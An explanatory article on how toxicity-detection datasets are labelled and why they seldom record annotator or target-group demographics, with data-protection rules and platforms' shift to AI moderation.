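# The scarcity of toxicity datasets with demographic information, and its effect on protecting minorities from online abuse

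## How a toxicity detector is built, and whose identity matters

Toxicity detection is the automatic identification of abusive comments online. Newspapers, forums and social media companies use it to decide which comments to hide, remove or pass to a human moderator. A comment is toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or hateful enough to drive people out of a discussion. Hate speech, which attacks people for belonging to a group, is the kind of toxicity that matters most for minorities.

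Developers build a toxicity detector by collecting comments, having people label them, and training a statistical model to reproduce the labels, because nobody has a rule that cleanly separates toxic comments from harmless ones. The people who label, called annotators or raters, often disagree, partly along lines of ethnicity, religion, gender and sexual orientation. Few datasets record who the annotators were, and many do not record which group a comment attacks, so it is hard to find out whether a detector works as well for the people abuse harms most as it does for everyone else.

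### One comment, from collection to removal

Suppose a local newspaper reports that a town has elected a Muslim councillor, and a reader comments, "Great, another Muslim on the council. There goes the neighbourhood." The comment is ambiguous because its second sentence is an old complaint about unwelcome newcomers that members of minorities also use as a joke about themselves.

Most comments are harmless, so dataset builders search for likely abuse rather than pay annotators to read a random sample. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) examined 135 datasets in 36 languages and found that 73 used keywords or hashtags to select comments. Builders also commonly collected whatever was posted to particular pages or accounts (26 datasets) or written by particular users (25). A keyword search finds the invented comment because it contains the word "Muslim", but would miss "Great,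 another one of them on the council". The sample therefore overrepresents comments that name their target.

The builder then shows the comment to five annotators and asks whether it is toxic. Four annotators who aren't Muslim take it for a harmless joke, but the fifth, who is Muslim, marks it as toxic.

The builder then combines the annotators' judgments into one label, usually by majority vote. This step is called aggregation, and here it labels the comment "not toxic". Some builders also release per-annotator labels, which record each person's judgment. If this builder does not, users of the dataset cannot recover the fifth annotator's objection.

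In training, the model receives the comment and its label along with thousands of others, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The newspaper then installs the detector. When another reader posts nearly the same words a year later, the detector returns a score between 0 and 1, say 0.3. The newspaper removes comments that score above a threshold of 0.7, so this one stays up.

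In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective, a free toxicity detector from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that was the field's standard tool for years. They explain that a Perspective score reflects the model's confidence on an artificial scale, for which Jigsaw assumed that half of all comments are toxic. A score of 0.3 does not mean that three in ten annotators objected, nor does it measure how severe the comment is. Researchers nonetheless labelled comments toxic if they scored above a threshold such as 0.7, often without reporting the threshold.

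### Author, target and annotator

The demographics of three different people could accompany this comment, and each record has its own use.

If the author is Muslim, the comment is probably self-mockery. Records about authors let researchers check whether a detector silences the people it should protect. Hartmann and colleagues collect evidence that one detector, Perspective, disproportionately flagged African American English, content by or about LGBTQ people, and reclaimed slurs, which are insults that a group has taken over for its own use. Perspective scores a short text in isolation, so it gives a Muslim's joke and a bigot's complaint the same score if the words are the same.

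The target group is the social group that a comment attacks or is about, in this case Muslims. If a dataset records the target group, testers can select the comments about Muslims and count the detector's errors on them separately. Builders can use the same record earlier, to send those comments to Muslim annotators.

Demographic information about annotators shows whether their disagreements follow group lines. Without it, a lone dissent in a four-to-one vote looks like a careless mistake, even if the dissenter was the only Muslim annotator. Jigsaw never documented its annotators' demographics. As a result, Hartmann and colleagues write, outsiders can measure Perspective's disparities but cannot explain them. The over-flagging of a dialect, for example, might come from who the annotators were, their instructions or the texts they happened to see.

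For protecting minorities, the most useful fact is whether an annotator identifies with the target group of the comment being labelled. Those who do are ingroup annotators for that comment, and all others are outgroup annotators. For example, a straight Muslim woman is an ingroup annotator for the councillor comment but an outgroup annotator for a comment about gay men. A dataset that records only annotators' demographics or only target groups therefore cannot show who was an ingroup annotator for which comments.

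### Missed harm, amplified harm and the two error rates

Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) named two kinds of disagreement between ingroup and outgroup annotators in *ModelCitizens*, a dataset of 6,822 posts about eight groups. One is missed harm, where ingroup annotators find a comment toxic and outgroup annotators do not. The councillor comment may be an example, though one Muslim annotator's judgment is weak evidence of what Muslims think. To avoid relying on a single annotator's judgment, Suvarna and colleagues collected six labels per post, three from ingroup annotators and three from outgroup annotators.

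A comment is a case of amplified harm when outgroup annotators find it toxic and ingroup annotators do not. If the Muslim annotator had recognised a familiar joke while the other four took offence on Muslims' behalf, the same comment would have been a candidate for amplified harm, and the majority vote would have taught the detector to delete it. In *ModelCitizens*, the two sides disagreed on 27.5% of posts, and for most of the groups amplified harm was the more common kind of disagreement. The posts were machine-written and all the annotators lived in the United States, so the proportions may differ for real comments or in other countries.

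The effect of such disagreements on users can be measured by recall and the false positive rate. Recall is the share of toxic comments that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless comments that it flags. Suppose a test set has 1,000 comments about Muslims, of which 200 are toxic. If the detector flags 120 of those 200, its recall is 60%, and 80 abusive comments stay online. If it also flags 40 of the 800 harmless ones, its false positive rate is 5%. Lowering the threshold catches more abuse but also removes more harmless comments.

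Both figures depend on which comments are "truly" toxic, which in practice means which comments are labelled toxic. Leaving the councillor comment up is an error that lowers recall if the Muslim annotator's label is used, but a correct decision if the majority's label is used. A detector that developers train and test on majority votes can therefore score very well while missing the same abuse the majority missed.

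### Personal opinion or written policy

The five annotators in the example had to answer "Is this toxic?", which might mean "Does it offend you?" or "Does it break the rules?" In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argued that dataset builders should choose one of these questions and state which. In descriptive labelling, annotators give their own view, and the dataset works like a detailed opinion survey. In prescriptive labelling, they apply a written policy, whether or not they agree with it.

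An experiment by Röttger and colleagues showed how much the choice matters. They randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group answered whether they personally felt that each post was hateful. Another judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines. A control group answered the same question as the second group, but with only a short definition.

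| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, where 0 is the agreement expected from guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. The control group, which was given a brief definition, agreed no more than the group asked for personal opinions, and annotators in both groups were mostly divided over the same posts. A dataset whose builder gave annotators a sentence or two of definition is therefore probably a survey of opinions, whatever the builder intended.

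Annotators can agree closely and still be following flawed guidelines. Somebody has to decide which view the guidelines encode, and Röttger and colleagues warn that the process can disregard minority beliefs if marginalised people have no part in it. In prescriptive labelling, then, the identity of the people who write the policy matters more, and that of the annotators matters less. The annotators' identity still matters, though, because no policy covers every case. If a policy forbids "statements that members of a religion are unwelcome in public life", annotators still have to decide whether the councillor comment is such a statement or a parody of one, and they will draw on their own experience to do it. For this reason, Röttger and colleagues advise recruiting a diverse group of annotators even for prescriptive work.

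Disagreement between annotators should also be handled differently in descriptive and prescriptive datasets. In a descriptive dataset, a four-to-one split is useful information that a majority vote discards. The same split in a prescriptive dataset is a problem to fix, because either someone misapplied the policy or the policy has a gap. Annotators usually do not record which rule they applied, so the source of the problem is hard to find. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) therefore proposes that datasets include the applicable guidelines for each item along with its label. Prescriptive labels can also go out of date. Wang and colleagues note that both Meta and X have changed their rules on hate speech against transgender people, and developers cannot learn how to apply a new rule from labels made under an old one.

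Perspective fell between the two approaches. Jigsaw publicly defined a toxic comment as one that was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave, but Hartmann and colleagues report that its instructions let annotators apply the label if a comment met either condition. Whether a comment drives people away also depends on who is reading. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there, so toxic posts evidently keep some readers on the site.

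### How platforms moderate in late 2026

Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but its last day of service is 31 December, according to the shutdown notice on Jigsaw's *Perspective API* page. Jigsaw stopped taking new requests for access after February and offers no help with moving to another tool. It says it is closing the service because AI has advanced and demand for a standalone detector has fallen. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for the forum software Discourse, a user who asked what to do next was advised to switch to a general language model.

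With a language model, unlike the newspaper's detector, the operator supplies a written policy and a comment, and the model returns a verdict, perhaps with reasons. The largest platforms are moving in this direction. In March 2026 Meta (2026), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, said it would introduce more advanced AI enforcement "over the next few years", as each system proved consistently better than existing methods, and would rely less on outside contractors. People would still make the most serious decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts. The schedule now looks shorter. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported in June that Meta had told the news site Axios that AI already did half of its content review. *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026) cites a Financial Times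 report of a target above 90% by the end of the year for specific content formats.

Meta's early published results cover scams, impersonation, stolen accounts and sexual solicitation, but not hate speech. On solicitation, the new systems caught twice as much violating content as human teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Hate speech is a harder test because judgments about it depend more on who is judging than judgments about scams do.

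On 25 November 2026 the Guardian reported that Meta employees were worried about the company's AI moderation systems. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises their account that the systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that break no rule. The employees also say that some of the remaining human teams have half their former staff and that users find mistakes harder to reverse. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems on average made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more real violations. Both accounts can be true, because the employees offer impressions without error rates, and an average over all content can improve while results for a small group or language get worse.

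The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, has asked for evidence that could settle the matter. Days after the March announcement, its co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better moderation in neglected languages in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. They also warned that AI still handles sarcasm, humour and coded language poorly, and urged Meta to audit its systems regularly and publish how they perform across cultures. On 1 October the Board opened a wider inquiry with *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). The inquiry is meant to produce guidance for the whole industry, and the Board has been taking public comments.

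### What labels are for when a language model moderates

A moderator that follows written instructions still needs labelled comments, at least for testing. Suvarna and colleagues compared general language models' classifications with ingroup annotators' labels on 669 posts. OpenAI's GPT-4o matched the labels on 67.9% of posts, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 69.2% and OpenAI's o4-mini on 69.7%, against 58.6% for Perspective. Since about 40% of the dataset's posts are toxic, a program that labelled everything harmless would have scored roughly 60%. These models are far behind those of late 2026, which may do much better, but testing the newer models requires the same kind of labels. Using a second language model to produce the labels risks repeating the first one's errors. Researchers had this problem with Perspective when they used it both to label training data and to grade the models trained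 on them. Hartmann and colleagues therefore recommend human labels for new evaluations wherever possible.

Developers also use labels to fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on examples of a particular task. When Suvarna and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on ingroup labels, its accuracy rose from 64.3% to 75.2%. Accuracy rose to 72.3% with outgroup labels and to 74.9% with a majority vote of both groups. The gap between the majority vote and the ingroup labels is about two posts in the test set, so most of the gain came from having human labels for such posts at all. But ingroup annotators cast half the votes, a far larger share than a small minority would have in an ordinary pool of annotators.

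The remaining use of annotators' demographic information is in writing the policy. When a language model takes its definition of toxicity from a prompt, whoever writes the prompt chooses the definition, as Hartmann and colleagues observe. CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns against online antisemitism, told the Oversight Board about an Instagram video celebrating the Holocaust in which a juice box emoji stood for Jews because "juice" sounds like "Jews". A policy writer who doesn't know this code won't think to mention it. Comparing Jewish annotators' labels with everyone else's would bring such posts to the writer's attention as cases of missed harm.

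## How many datasets record annotators and targets

Wang and colleagues found no annotator demographics for more than half of the hate speech datasets they reviewed (78 of 135). The others usually report annotators' age (33 datasets), gender (33) or language (32). Few report details that would show whether an annotator belongs to a group under attack. Only 16 datasets give annotators' race or ethnicity and 6 their sexual orientation, and the review has no figure for religion or disability. Three datasets report political leaning, which may also affect what people find hateful.

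The gap matters most for crowdsourced datasets, whose builders recruit many strangers online. These annotators may be more diverse than a handful of colleagues, but Wang et al. point out that nobody can check this unless the builders report who took part. Their count covers mainly public research datasets, so it does not show what companies record about their own annotators.

### Which groups the comments attack

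*The Unseen Targets of Hate* (Yu, Sen and colleagues, 2024) surveys the target groups in 492 datasets of hate speech, cyberbullying, toxicity and similar abuse. The researchers screened 2,533 papers and kept the 341 that introduced these datasets, all published up to March 2022. The papers for 178 datasets (36%) treat abuse as a general phenomenon and name no target group. Across all 492, the most common targets are race (38%), gender (35%), religion (32%), sexuality (22%) and political affiliation (19%). Age, disability, social class and body image are rare.

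Even these percentages overstate how much usable data there is, because the categories are broad. A dataset counts under "religion" whether it concerns Muslims, Christians or both, so a developer who needs comments about Muslims cannot assume that all of the 32% are relevant. Language narrows the choice further, since 61% of the datasets are in English and 8% are in Arabic, the next most common language. Race is the most frequent target in English, German and Italian datasets, gender in Spanish and French ones, and religion in Arabic, Turkish and Indonesian ones. Someone building a detector of religious hatred in Spanish would therefore find much less data than they might expect from the totals.

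Many of the datasets are also unavailable. Yu and colleagues found that 251 (51%) were offered publicly or on request, but the links for 21 of those were wrong or expired, which leaves 230.

The field became more varied after 2017, with more target groups per dataset and more languages. It is less clear whether the share of datasets in English has fallen since the review ended. Wang and colleagues, who searched for papers until February 2025, found English in a smaller share of their datasets (55 of 135) than the review did, but they chose datasets differently and saw no decline over time.

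### Targets in the definition, the labels and the comments

A paper can name a target group without the dataset recording it. Yu and colleagues therefore distinguish three things:

- **Conceptualised targets** are the groups named in the paper's definition of hate.
- **Operationalised targets** are the groups that the builders took concrete steps to make visible in the data, for example by searching for comments about them or asking annotators to mark them.
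- **Detected targets** are the groups that turn up in the comments, whether or not the builders planned for them.

Suppose a dataset's definition of hate speech covers attacks based on religion or gender, but its annotators are asked to mark only attacks on women. Religion and gender are both conceptualised, but only gender is operationalised. If the comments also include insults aimed at disabled people, disability is a detected target, though neither the definition nor the labels cover it.

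Across all 492 datasets, Yu and colleagues counted the target groups a paper defined (conceptualised) together with those its dataset recorded (operationalised), because the two were often hard to tell apart. The 64% of datasets that name a target group is therefore an upper limit on how many label one. To see how far definitions and labels differ, three researchers read the papers behind 15 widely used datasets. Seven papers defined hate in terms of target groups but took no step to record them. Often the instructions mentioned the groups, but annotators only answered whether a comment was hateful. Three papers recorded exactly the targets they had defined, two recorded more, and three neither defined nor recorded any. Yu and colleagues chose the 15 datasets for convenience, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

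Yu and colleagues then searched the hateful comments in the same 15 datasets for words that refer to particular groups. They started with 51 terms that earlier researchers had picked from Hatebase, a public collection of hate speech vocabulary, and added words for categories such as age, body image and politics. In datasets whose papers named targets, a single category that the paper had not named accounted for 1% to 16% of the hateful comments. Such a mismatch can mislead developers, and Yu and colleagues give the example of a detector meant to find hatred of women, which might in practice detect opposition to left-wing politics if the two often occur together in the training data.

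The 16% is a rough figure. Yu and colleagues checked the word list by reading 33 of the comments it had matched, three for each of 11 categories. The list had identified the right target in 21 of them. They report this precision as 68%, but 21 out of 33 is 64%. About a third of the matches they checked were wrong, and three comments are too few to judge any one category, so some of the unplanned targets may not exist.

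The word list also misses attacks that do not name their target, such as "another one of them on the council", and Yu and colleagues did not measure how many. The list found no target in 35% of the hateful comments overall and in 76% of those in one Twitter dataset, though some of these comments may be insults not aimed at any group. The true mismatch could be smaller or larger than 16%, and people would have to read the comments to find out. The close reading of the papers is firmer evidence. It suggests that operationalising the targets is a simple remedy, because datasets whose builders had done so also contained more comments about those targets.

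### Described pools and linked labels

To compare how different groups judge comments, researchers need a dataset that links labels to annotators' demographics. A paper might report that its five annotators were three women and two men, aged 22 to 40, and that one was Muslim. But if the data file holds only one combined label per comment, readers can't tell whether the Muslim annotator objected to a particular comment.

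In a linked dataset, each row holds a comment, one annotator's judgment and a code for that annotator. Researchers can use the code to look up the annotator's age, religion and other traits, but it need not reveal anyone's name. They need these links to compare how Muslim and other annotators judged the same comments.

Wang and colleagues counted what papers report, so their figures do not show how many datasets link labels to individual annotators' demographics. Some of the 57 datasets with reported demographics may only describe the annotator pool as a whole. Their list of 78 datasets without demographics also includes Wulczyn and colleagues' 2017 collection of 159,463 Wikipedia comments. However, *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) used the gender and education of that collection's individual annotators. The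 collection does not record annotators' race.

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) lists 24 datasets that keep per-annotator labels and report annotators' identity or background. Thirteen concern toxicity, hate, offensive language or chatbot safety, and ten of those are in English only. The other 11 cover topics such as irony or paraphrase. The list is not exhaustive, as it omits the Wikipedia comments and *ModelCitizens*, but there are clearly far fewer linked datasets than the 492 that Yu and colleagues found.

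### The main linked datasets

The largest dataset in the first table below, by Kumar and colleagues (2021), contains comments from Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan. Measuring Hate Speech draws on Twitter, Reddit and YouTube. Sap and colleagues (2022) collected a much smaller set to study annotators' beliefs. POPQUORN uses annotators chosen to resemble the US population, while NLPositionality uses volunteers from many countries. DICES consists of two sets of conversations with chatbots.

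Most of the sizes in the table come from later studies that reused the data. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) gives those for Kumar, Sap and DICES, and *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2025) gives those for Measuring Hate Speech. Brown and colleagues give those for POPQUORN and NLPositionality. A dash means that these studies give no figure.

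| Dataset | Posts | Annotators | Labels per post | Annotator traits | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar (2021) | 106,035 | 17,280 | 5 | Age, gender, transgender status, ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation, education, politics, parenthood, experience of toxicity | English |
| Measuring Hate Speech (2022) | 39,565 | 8,472 | About 3.5 | Age, gender, ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation, education, income, politics | English |
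| Sap (2022) | 626 | – | 5 to 6 | Age, gender, ethnicity, politics, racial attitudes, views on free speech | English |
| POPQUORN, offensiveness part (2023) | 1,500 | 262 | – | Age, sex, ethnicity, education | English |
| NLPositionality, toxicity part (2023) | 299 | 1,082 | – | Age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, country, native language | English |
| DICES-350 (2023) | 350 | – | 123 | Age, gender, ethnicity, education | English |
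| DICES-990 (2023) | 990 | – | About 73 | Age, gender, ethnicity, education | English |
| *ModelCitizens* (2025) | 6,822 | – | 6 | Whether the annotator belongs to the target group | English |

Xu and Jurgens list seven more datasets on toxicity, hate or offence, without their sizes:

| Dataset | Subject | Annotator traits | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndoToxic2024 | Hate speech and toxicity | Disability, ethnicity, religion, gender, LGBTQ identity, age, education, job status, presidential vote | Indonesian |
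| D3CODE | Offensive language | Age, gender, social and economic status, country, moral values | Several, from 21 countries |
| CREHate | Hate speech | Country, gender, ethnicity | English, from five countries |
| GBV | Gender-based violence online | Gender, age, ethnicity, answers to psychological surveys | English |
| VOICED | Offence on others' behalf | Age, gender, ethnicity, politics | English |
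| ArMIS | Misogyny and sexism | Gender, religious beliefs | Arabic |
| Google Specialized Rater Pools | Toxicity | Membership of an African American, LGBTQ or general US pool | English |

Xu and Jurgens report annotators' disability for only one of the survey's 13 datasets, IndoToxic2024, which is in Indonesian. Researchers therefore can't use any of them to study whether disabled people judge abuse in English differently.

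A dataset can also describe its annotators in detail without recording which groups the comments target. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026) note in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks* that nobody has labelled the target groups in Kumar's data. They had to predict the targets with a separate model, which was right for 77% to 87% of comments in Measuring Hate Speech, depending on the group. Kumar's data therefore cannot show directly which annotators were judging comments about their own group.

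### Few labels from small groups

With a fixed budget, a builder can collect a few labels on many comments or many labels on a few. Kumar's data takes the first approach and DICES the second. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos tested how many annotators per comment are needed to tell whether a demographic group explains a split in the ratings. Their estimates became steadier as they added annotators, with little further gain beyond about 20, and they know of no dataset except DICES with a substantial number of annotators per comment. Having only five labels per comment is a severe problem because their measure needs at least three annotators from a group. If three men and two women rate a comment, it can assess the men's ratings but not the women's.

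The numbers are even lower for small minorities. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos sampled 60,000 comments from Kumar's data and kept those with split ratings and annotators from more than one group. This left 31 labels from transgender annotators in their analysis of transgender identity, and 25 from Hispanic annotators and 1,253 from white annotators in their analysis of ethnicity. The full dataset contains more labels from all these groups. An average annotator in Kumar's data supplied about 31 labels, as many as remained from all transgender annotators combined. The study's strongest effect is for transgender annotators, but 31 labels are too few to determine whether it is real.

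A pool of annotators that mirrors the population still has few people from each minority. POPQUORN had 262 annotators, of whom 65 were from all non-white ethnic groups combined. A minority that makes up 1% of the population would have two or three annotators in a pool of that size.

Measuring Hate Speech has far more annotators, but most of them do not belong to the groups its comments attack. According to Giorgi and colleagues, Muslims make up 38% of the religious targets in the dataset but only 0.7% of the annotators who gave their religion, or 56 people. At the dataset's average of about 16 labels per annotator, those 56 would have supplied roughly 900 of its 135,556 labels, on comments about all kinds of targets. The dataset had 51 Middle Eastern annotators and 28 Pacific Islanders. Giorgi and colleagues could not get statistically significant results for some of the smallest groups.

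Gupta and colleagues left Middle Eastern people, Native Americans and Pacific Islanders out of their study of the same dataset because it had too few labels pairing annotators and targets from these groups. Even among the four ethnic groups they kept, ingroup annotators are scarce for every minority. Asian annotators made 621 of the 7,394 judgments on comments about Asian people, or 8%. The ingroup share was also 8% for comments about Latino people, 10% for Black people and 76% for white people. In *ModelCitizens*, it is 50% for every group by design.

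## Why demographic information is rarely collected or released

A dataset builder who believes that every comment has one correct label has little reason to ask who the annotators are. Such a builder would treat the lone objection to the councillor comment as a mistake, and hired five annotators so that the majority could outvote mistakes. Much of the missing demographic information is never collected for this reason, before anyone considers money or law.

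### One correct label per comment

*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) distinguishes four levels of detail in published datasets. The most common is a single combined label for each comment. Some dataset builders publish the share of annotators who chose each label, for example that 20% found a comment toxic. Others publish each annotator's labels under an anonymous code, and a few add demographic information about the annotators.

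In 48 of the 135 datasets that Wang and colleagues reviewed, the builders settle disagreements between annotators by simple majority. In 27 they bring in extra annotators, and in 8 they hold meetings. In nine they drop the disputed comments, which removes the cases where ingroup and outgroup annotators are most likely to differ.

Many datasets are in effect opinion surveys, in which a majority vote doesn't make a label correct. Treating disagreement as error is still sometimes sensible, because some crowdworkers click carelessly and prescriptive labelling, in which annotators apply a set definition, needs one answer per comment. Bhandari (2023), in *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, argues that a dataset builder with a precise enough codebook can hire annotators who share none of the victims' experiences.

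AI practitioners know that annotators' backgrounds matter. For *Annotator Diversity in Data Practices*, Kapania and Taylor (2023) interviewed 16 practitioners and surveyed 44. The practitioners had thought carefully about diversity but rarely planned for it when commissioning labels, which they blamed on operational barriers. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024), which discusses the same research, adds that practitioners tended to confuse diversity with bias and to see it as variability to be corrected.

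Prabhakaran and colleagues tested whether majority labels represent all annotators. In datasets of hate speech, sentiment and emotion, they measured each annotator's agreement with the majority, again as a kappa score. In the emotion data, 27 of 82 annotators scored below 0.3 for disgust. The hate speech dataset did not include annotators' backgrounds, so the researchers compared demographic groups using the sentiment data. White annotators averaged 0.42 and Black annotators 0.37, a small but statistically significant difference. Gender and politics made no significant difference. The result needs checking, since the reported test implies about 2,390 annotators and the dataset has 1,481.

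Payment rules can discourage annotators from recording disagreement. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, says workers on crowdsourcing sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk often report that clients disapprove of subjective answers and refuse to pay for work that departs from instructions. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey in which 94% of crowdworkers had at some point had work rejected or gone unpaid. A Muslim annotator who expects the majority to find the councillor comment harmless therefore has a financial reason to label it harmless too. If many do so, a dataset that records religion will make the judgments of Muslims and non-Muslims look more alike than they are.

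Munir and colleagues also describe a newer arrangement in which a language model drafts the labels and people check them. They argue that the drafts anchor the checkers' judgments. If so, the checkers' demographics would explain less about the final labels, because those labels would partly reflect the model's drafts.

### Getting the comments

Of the 135 datasets in Wang and colleagues' review, 70 use posts from Twitter, now called X. In 2023 Bhandari described the services researchers use to download posts from Twitter, Reddit, YouTube and TikTok as free for most purposes. Twitter and Reddit began charging for much of this access the same year, which made new datasets more expensive.

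Restricted access also makes it harder to repair old datasets. A researcher could in principle show the old comments to Muslim annotators and add the missing labels. However, some dataset builders publish only each post's identification number, which protects authors but prevents later researchers from retrieving posts that the author or platform has deleted. Toxic comments are probably lost most often, since moderators try to delete abuse and leave harmless comments alone.

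Restricted access to posts is a secondary cause, because dataset builders who already have the comments can collect demographic information from new annotators, whatever the platform charges for access.

### Finding annotators from small groups

Crowdsourcing sites have many annotators, but they are not representative of the public. Díaz and colleagues report that women make up over 60% of crowdworkers in the United States, while men are the majority in most other countries. In poorer countries, the workers are disproportionately young, educated men of high social standing. Some sites also let clients exclude workers from entire countries. Someone building a dataset can therefore collect thousands of labels for text about an ethnic or religious group without reaching many of its members.

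Díaz and colleagues note that many people take up crowdwork because illness or disability keeps them at home. Disabled annotators may therefore already be labelling comments for toxicity datasets, and the shortage of data on disability may arise partly because dataset creators don't ask about it.

When a site does not already know which workers belong to a group, the builder has to screen them. If 4.5% of workers belong to the group, the builder must screen about 22 people on average to find one (1/0.045), and about 67 to find three. After 22 screenings there is still a 36% chance of having found nobody, and a builder who wants a 95% chance of finding at least one person must screen 66.

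The cost of finding annotators from a minority group through screening depends mainly on the group's size. If the screening question takes a minute and the dataset builder pays $12 an hour, each screening costs 20 cents. For a group that makes up 4.5% of workers, finding each eligible annotator costs about $4.40, so cost is a poor reason to leave the group out. For a group that makes up 0.1% of workers, the builder needs 1,000 screenings and $200 per annotator. A site with 5,000 active workers would have only about five members of that group, however much the builder was willing to pay. Screening for several groups with one questionnaire spreads the cost but doesn't increase the number of eligible workers.

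### Labelling firms

Many developers never meet their annotators, because they buy labels from firms that recruit and manage them. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) traces how this changed what Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published about the people who rate its chatbots' answers. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers hired raters through two online labour sites and reported that the group was entirely US-based, 68% white, almost evenly split between men and women, and 10% LGBTQ+. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, the company instead stated that several "data work platforms" were responsible for engaging and managing the workers.

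The later statements do not establish whether those firms recorded demographic information or whether Anthropic received it. They do show how such information can go unpublished without anyone deciding to hide it. A labelling firm has to know whom to pay, but its client needs only the labels to train a model. A newspaper buying toxicity labels this way would have to request demographic information in the contract, and the firm would have to collect it from the workers.

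Small academic teams can learn about their annotators' backgrounds but often have too few annotators to analyse how those backgrounds affect labels. *GENDIS* (2026), a dataset of YouTube comments about gender from India, Kenya and Nigeria, used nine annotators, three from each country. Eight volunteered information about their backgrounds, and the researchers supplied what they knew about the ninth. The team could report everyone's nationality and gender, but three people per country were too few to link disagreements to any demographic trait.

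### What European law allows

A screening question about religion or sexual orientation collects sensitive information from everyone who answers it. In the earlier example, the builder learns the religion of 22 workers in order to hire one. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, prohibits organisations from collecting, storing or otherwise processing special category data unless an exception applies. This category covers a person's ethnicity, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, trade union membership, health, sex life and sexual orientation, as well as genetic data and biometric data that identify someone. Disability generally falls under health. Age, gender and education are not on the list.

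The GDPR makes one exception for annotators who explicitly consent to a stated use of their information, and another for scientific research, subject to safeguards in EU or national law. Dataset builders who replace names with codes still need an exception if someone can connect the codes to people. *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues, 2020) quotes a legal specialist in online advertising: "even pseudonymous data is regulated". The GDPR adds paperwork and security duties, but a builder may ask willing annotators about their religion.

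Consent is less practical for a company that wants to know whether its detector wrongly removes comments by Muslims. The company would have to ask a large number of users for their religion, and many would refuse or ignore the question. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, allowed the use of special category data without consent where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but only by providers of high-risk AI systems. The Act's high-risk uses include hiring, education and policing, but not ordinary comment moderation, so a toxicity detector did not qualify.

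*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced Article 10(5) with Article 4a on 27 July 2026, six days before Article 10(5) was due to apply. Article 4a keeps the permission for providers of high-risk systems and extends it to organisations that use those systems, and to providers and users of all other AI systems and models. The regulation also postponed most duties concerning high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, but Article 4a is in a chapter that already applies.

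A company can now process demographic data for a toxicity detector, but it must show that this is strictly necessary to address a possible bias that is likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. A detector that deletes Muslims' jokes, or misses threats against them, plausibly harms their freedom of expression or their right to equal treatment. However, the legislators' example was software that assesses applications for permits and licences, so a regulator might want evidence that moderation errors have serious enough effects.

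Under Article 4a of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, the company must also show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough, and record why. It must secure the sensitive data, limit their reuse and control who sees them. No other party may receive or access them, and the company must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The National Law Review reports that European data protection authorities had recommended in January 2026 that such processing be strictly necessary, clearly defined and subject to robust safeguards.

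These conditions suit a private check for bias better than a public dataset. A company could compare its detector's false positive rates for Muslim and non-Muslim users, correct any disparity and delete its records of users' religion. It could not use Article 4a to publish those records for other researchers. The ban on access by other parties may also prevent a labelling firm from using the article to pass annotators' details to its client.

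University researchers gain even less from the change. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, so a university's experimental detector probably falls outside Article 4a too. Its developers still need explicit consent or another exception under the GDPR.

### The United Kingdom and the United States

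Britain gave companies official guidance on using sensitive data to test AI systems for fairness years before the EU extended its own permission to ordinary AI systems. Andrus and colleagues report that during their study the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, published guidance on how to use special category data lawfully for this purpose. The Data Protection Act 2018 already allowed organisations, under certain conditions, to process information about ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality of opportunity or treatment. Andrus and colleagues did not yet know whether the guidance would change what companies did.

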